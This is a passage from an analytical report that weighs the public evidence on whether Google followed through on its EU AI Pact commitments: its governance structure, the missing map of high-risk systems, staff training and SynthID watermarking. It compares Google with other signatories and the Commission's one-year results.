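| Meta | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| X and xAI | No | Safety chapter only (xAI) | No | Yes (Musk) |
| Apple | No | No | No | No |
| TikTok | No | No | No | No |

All four Pact signatories in the table later signed the GPAI Code, compared with two of the six other companies, or three counting xAI's partial signature. That suggests some consistency, but ten famous companies are a small and unrepresentative sample, and the connection is weaker in the full lists. Of the 21 companies that the Commission lists as signing the whole Code, only nine also appear on its list of Pact signatories. The most likely reason so many signed the stricter Code but not the looser Pact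 is that the Code helps a model developer prove that it complies with the law, while the Pact offers mainly advice and publicity.

Staying out of the Pact was thus a poor guide to what a company would do next. Google's signature does fit its later behaviour, since it signed both EU codes despite its criticisms. But the lists show only which companies signed, and Meta may have mapped its high-risk systems as carefully as Google without promising to. Unlike Meta, Google agreed to report publicly on its work under the Pact.

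## What the published reports show about Google's follow-through

Google's report to the AI Office, if it submitted one, is not public. The Commission has published only a summary covering all signatories, without naming any company. Google's own publications describe an extensive system for reviewing AI products and a watermark for AI-generated content, but they contain no list of high-risk systems and very little about staff training. None of them mentions the Pact, and much of the work they describe began before Google signed.

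### The Commission's one-year results

On 15 December 2025 the AI Office held an event in Brussels to mark the Pact's first year. The European Commission announced that day that it had received 105 reports from signatories, who by then numbered more than 230. It said that all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the core commitments and that more than half had taken on additional measures.

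Each company reports twelve months after joining, so those that signed during 2025 had nothing due yet. The 105 reports are therefore better compared with the 115 companies that Stieffatre counted at the signing than with all 230, which would give about 46 per cent. By Stieffatre's count, at least ten of the first signatories had not reported by the anniversary, and the number is higher if any of the 105 reports came from companies that joined later. The Commission has not said which companies were late, so Google may or may not be among them.

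Starting an internal process requires little, since a company could say it had initiated both a governance strategy and a mapping after one planning meeting. It is also unclear how the Commission knew that all signatories had started both when at least 125 had not yet reported. It may have asked them when they joined or treated signing as the first step.

The Commission also cannot have taken its figure for additional measures from the reports alone, because more than half of 230 companies is at least 116, which is more than the number of reports. It probably counted the optional commitments that companies selected when they signed. The Commission had already given the same share, "more than half", on the day of the first signatures, so the figure does not measure progress since then.

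The Commission has also described the additional work in two ways. Its announcement mentioned human oversight, risk mitigation and transparency about AI-generated content, all optional commitments in the pledge. Its separate page, *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, listed free training, help for smaller companies, and the adaptation of tools built for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. None of those three is an optional commitment in the pledge text.

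The Commission was more specific about the difficulties companies faced. Signatories wanted standards and guidance to arrive in time, and they struggled to see how the AI Act fitted with other laws. They also had trouble raising awareness of the Act and balancing innovation with compliance, and worried about how regulators would treat future AI technology. In *AI Pact Marks First Anniversary*, Lam (2026) gave a participant's account of the event on behalf of Jus Mundi, a legal technology company. According to Lam, companies found that mapping AI systems required teams from several disciplines, and many relied on their existing privacy and cybersecurity staff.

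The Commission said this feedback, including comments on the cost of compliance, contributed to its Digital Omnibus proposal. The Pact thus let companies argue for lighter or later rules while they prepared for the existing ones. Their complaint about guidance was fair, since the official standards were late. Nobody outside the process can tell whether Google made the same arguments in a report, although it had publicly criticised the complexity of EU rules.

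### What Google and the Commission have not published

Neither Google nor the Commission has disclosed which optional commitments Google chose, if any. The Commission is partly responsible, because it had the signatories' consent to publish their choices. No public record shows Google taking part in the anniversary event. Lam named Jus Mundi, Ikea and IBM as early signatories but did not give a full list of those present.

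Other signatories have been more open. Atlassian, a software company that was also among the first to sign, named its five pledges: the three core commitments, plus two to give deployers clear information and make sure users know when they are dealing with AI. It also published a one-year report, *From Pledges to Practice*, on its initiatives, achievements and lessons learned. The report is the company's own account, but readers can at least compare it with the pledges.

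Google is also missing from the early versions of the Commission's collection of AI literacy practices. The AI Office compiled the collection from a survel that it first sent only to Pact signatories. The April 2025 version, the EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025), contains 28 entries from organisations including IBM, Booking.com, Workday and Palantir. Of these, 14 were fully in place, 13 partly in place and one only planned.

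This absence is weak evidence about Google's training, because most signatories had no entry either. The European Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025) also states that publication in the collection implied neither endorsement nor evaluation. The collection had grown to more than 40 practices by November 2025, according to the Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices*, but it is unclear whether Google was among the additions.

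### Google's governance structure

Google has published much more about governance than about the other two core commitments. Its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) appeared in February, less than five months after the signing. The report follows the four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) of a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Google wrote that models and applications must meet set requirements before launch, that executives review the test results and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch, and that assessments continue afterwards.

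Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published the following February, gives more detail about who decides. A forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory, approves model releases. Applications go through central risk reviews by experts and, in some cases, forums for particular kinds of product. An "AGI Futures Council" of senior managers and Alphabet board members sits above these bodies and advises on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

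The Pact pledge covers the reviews of applications, but not the DeepMind forum's decisions about new Gemini models or most of the tests for dangerous capabilities that take up much of the 2026 report.

The best evidence that the system works as described comes from outside assessors. In the 2025 report, Google said that the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace (its office software) had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It also reported that an outside evaluation had rated Google Cloud's AI governance "mature". The security firm Coalfire completed that evaluation before Google signed the Pact, since Manfra referred to it in July 2024.

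Google very probably has what the pledge calls an AI governance strategy. It is less clear how far that strategy prepares the company for the AI Act, the part of the commitment that matters most here. Neither progress report mentions the Act. Google Cloud's compliance page, *EU AI Act*, contains a two-paragraph summary of the law and a promise of further "helpful information". Manfra's post from before the signing remains the most detailed account of Google's preparation for the Act.

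### No published map of high-risk systems

Google has not published an inventory of its high-risk AI systems or a method for identifying them. The pledge did not require it to, and the company may have good reasons for keeping such a list private, particularly while the Commission's guidance on classification is unsettled. Without either, however, outsiders cannot check the one core commitment that still goes beyond the law.

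In the "Map" chapter of its 2025 report, Google describes a taxonomy of risks covering safety, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The pledge instead calls for a map of systems, sorted by what people use them for. A company could list possible harms without knowing which of its products score exams or rank job applicants.

Two practices described in the same report could help Google draw up the map it promised. Before launch, Google assesses which applications have "sufficiently great or novel risks" to need special testing. It is also investing in ways to trace the data and models behind each application. However, Google's criteria for risk may not match the Act's. A new video generator might need special testing because it is novel, even if the Act doesn't classify it as high-risk. The Act could also classify a fairly ordinary recruitment tool as high-risk.

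The 2026 report does describe one candidate, an AI model Google developed to screen patients for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Google says the model has supported nearly a million screenings. To meet medical device standards, the company obtained a CE marking, which indicates conformity with EU product rules. Google describes the model's use in India, Thailand and Australia but does not say how it would classify the system under the Act.

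Google understands what a mapping exercise is for. Manfra advised Google's cloud customers to consider assessing "the level of risk across your AI systems" as they prepared for the Act, but the company has not published the results of any such assessment of its own systems.

### Staff training and public courses

Google's clearest statement about training its own staff is in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which contains its answers to a public questionnaire for AI developers that grew out of a G7 initiative. Asked whether relevant staff receive training on governance policies and risk management, Google replied that its teams learn about "general and machine-learning-specific safety and security practices", its AI Principles and its responsible AI practices.

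In its answer, Google gives no figures and does not say which teams take part or how long the training lasts. It also does not explain how it adapts the training to people's existing knowledge, which signatories pledge to take into account. The topics suit engineers who build AI systems, but a recruiter or manager who uses one might need quite different topics.

Another signatory, Ingka Group, the largest Ikea retailer, has been more specific. Its 30-minute introductory course covers the critical evaluation of AI outputs and prohibited uses, according to RTIH's *Human centric Ikea nabs spot in European Commission's Repository of AI Literacy* (2025). Employees must complete their training before they can use advanced AI tools.

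Google writes much more about teaching the public. In its 2025 report, it said it had committed $120 million to AI education and training around the world and described Experience AI, a programme for teachers and students aged 11 to 14 that it developed with the Raspberry Pi Foundation. These efforts may be worthwhile, but they are not evidence that Google kept its pledge, because they are not for its staff. Treating "AI literacy" in Google's reports as the same thing as AI literacy in the Pact would overstate what the company has shown.

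### SynthID and the optional commitments

Google's watermarking closely fits the EU AI Office's optional commitment on marking AI-generated content. Google DeepMind's SynthID embeds a watermark in AI-generated images, audio, video or text. People cannot perceive the watermark, but software can detect it.

According to the 2025 report, the output of Google's generative AI products "typically" carries a SynthID watermark, and Google requires applications that generate audiovisual content to include SynthID or a similarly robust solution. In 2025 the company announced a portal where users can check content for the watermark and added a similar check to the Gemini app. It also began attaching C2PA metadata, an industry standard for recording how content was made, to images from its Nano Banana Pro model.

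This is good evidence that Google did the kind of work the commitment describes, though there are gaps. The word "typically" leaves room for exceptions, and the portal recognises only content made or altered with Google's own tools. In the Hiroshima questionnaire, Google called such technical solutions "still nascent and case-specific".

The published reports are poor evidence that the Pact led Google to do any of the work they describe. Google's image search was already using SynthID to label AI-generated pictures in 2023, before the AI Office had drafted any pledges. Google has not said which optional commitments it chose, so it may never have promised under the Pact to mark AI-generated content.

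Some of Google's other safeguards resemble the Pact's optional commitments but do not quite match them. In the 2026 report, under the heading "Mandatory human oversight", Google says that the AI agent in its Chrome browser needs a person's confirmation before it makes a payment or posts on social media. The Pact's commitment on human oversight applies to systems that the Act defines as high-risk, and a browser agent that helps with shopping would not normally be one.

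### Whether the signature changed what Google did

Most of the evidence was published after September 2024, but the reports often describe older work. The table lists the timing and the most plausible alternative explanation for each item. None of the sources for these items mentions the Pact.

| Evidence | Timing | Would it probably have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act readiness programme | Under way by July 2024 | Yes, to comply with the Act |
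| Launch reviews and governance forums | Described in 2025 and 2026; Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018 | Probably, under Google's own principles |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Reported in February 2025 | Probably, to reassure business customers |
| Map of high-risk systems | Nothing published | Unknown |
| Staff training | Described in April 2025 | Probably; a legal duty since February 2025 |
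| SynthID | In use by 2023; extended in 2025 | Yes at first; the extension probably, given the coming legal duty |

Google gives a different reason for its work. Richardson and King (2026) announced the 2026 report in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, where they called the company's AI Principles the "north star standards" that guide its research, products and business decisions. Google has published these reports every year since 2019, so the timing of the 2026 report, two months after the Pact's anniversary, was not a response to the pledge.

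Google's silence about the Pact does not prove that the Pact had no effect. The progress reports are for a worldwide audience, and a voluntary European scheme might have seemed too minor to include. The Hiroshima questionnaire is slightly stronger evidence. In it, Google gave two examples of voluntary commitments it had signed, one on deceptive AI in elections and one on child safety, but left out the Pact, which it had signed only seven months earlier. Its answers also showed that it was willing to discuss its AI practices in detail in public.

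Atlassian, by contrast, says that taking part in the Pact "prompted" it to look closely at its AI governance and assess what it had achieved. A company has an interest in saying so at an anniversary event, but the claim is plausible, because having to write a report gives staff a deadline and a reason to find out what colleagues have done.

The same could have happened inside Google, most plausibly with the mapping of high-risk systems, which the law did not yet require. But the readiness programme could also explain that work. A report from Google showing when the mapping began and when its main changes were made would help to distinguish the pact's effect from the programme's. The AI Office may already have such a report.
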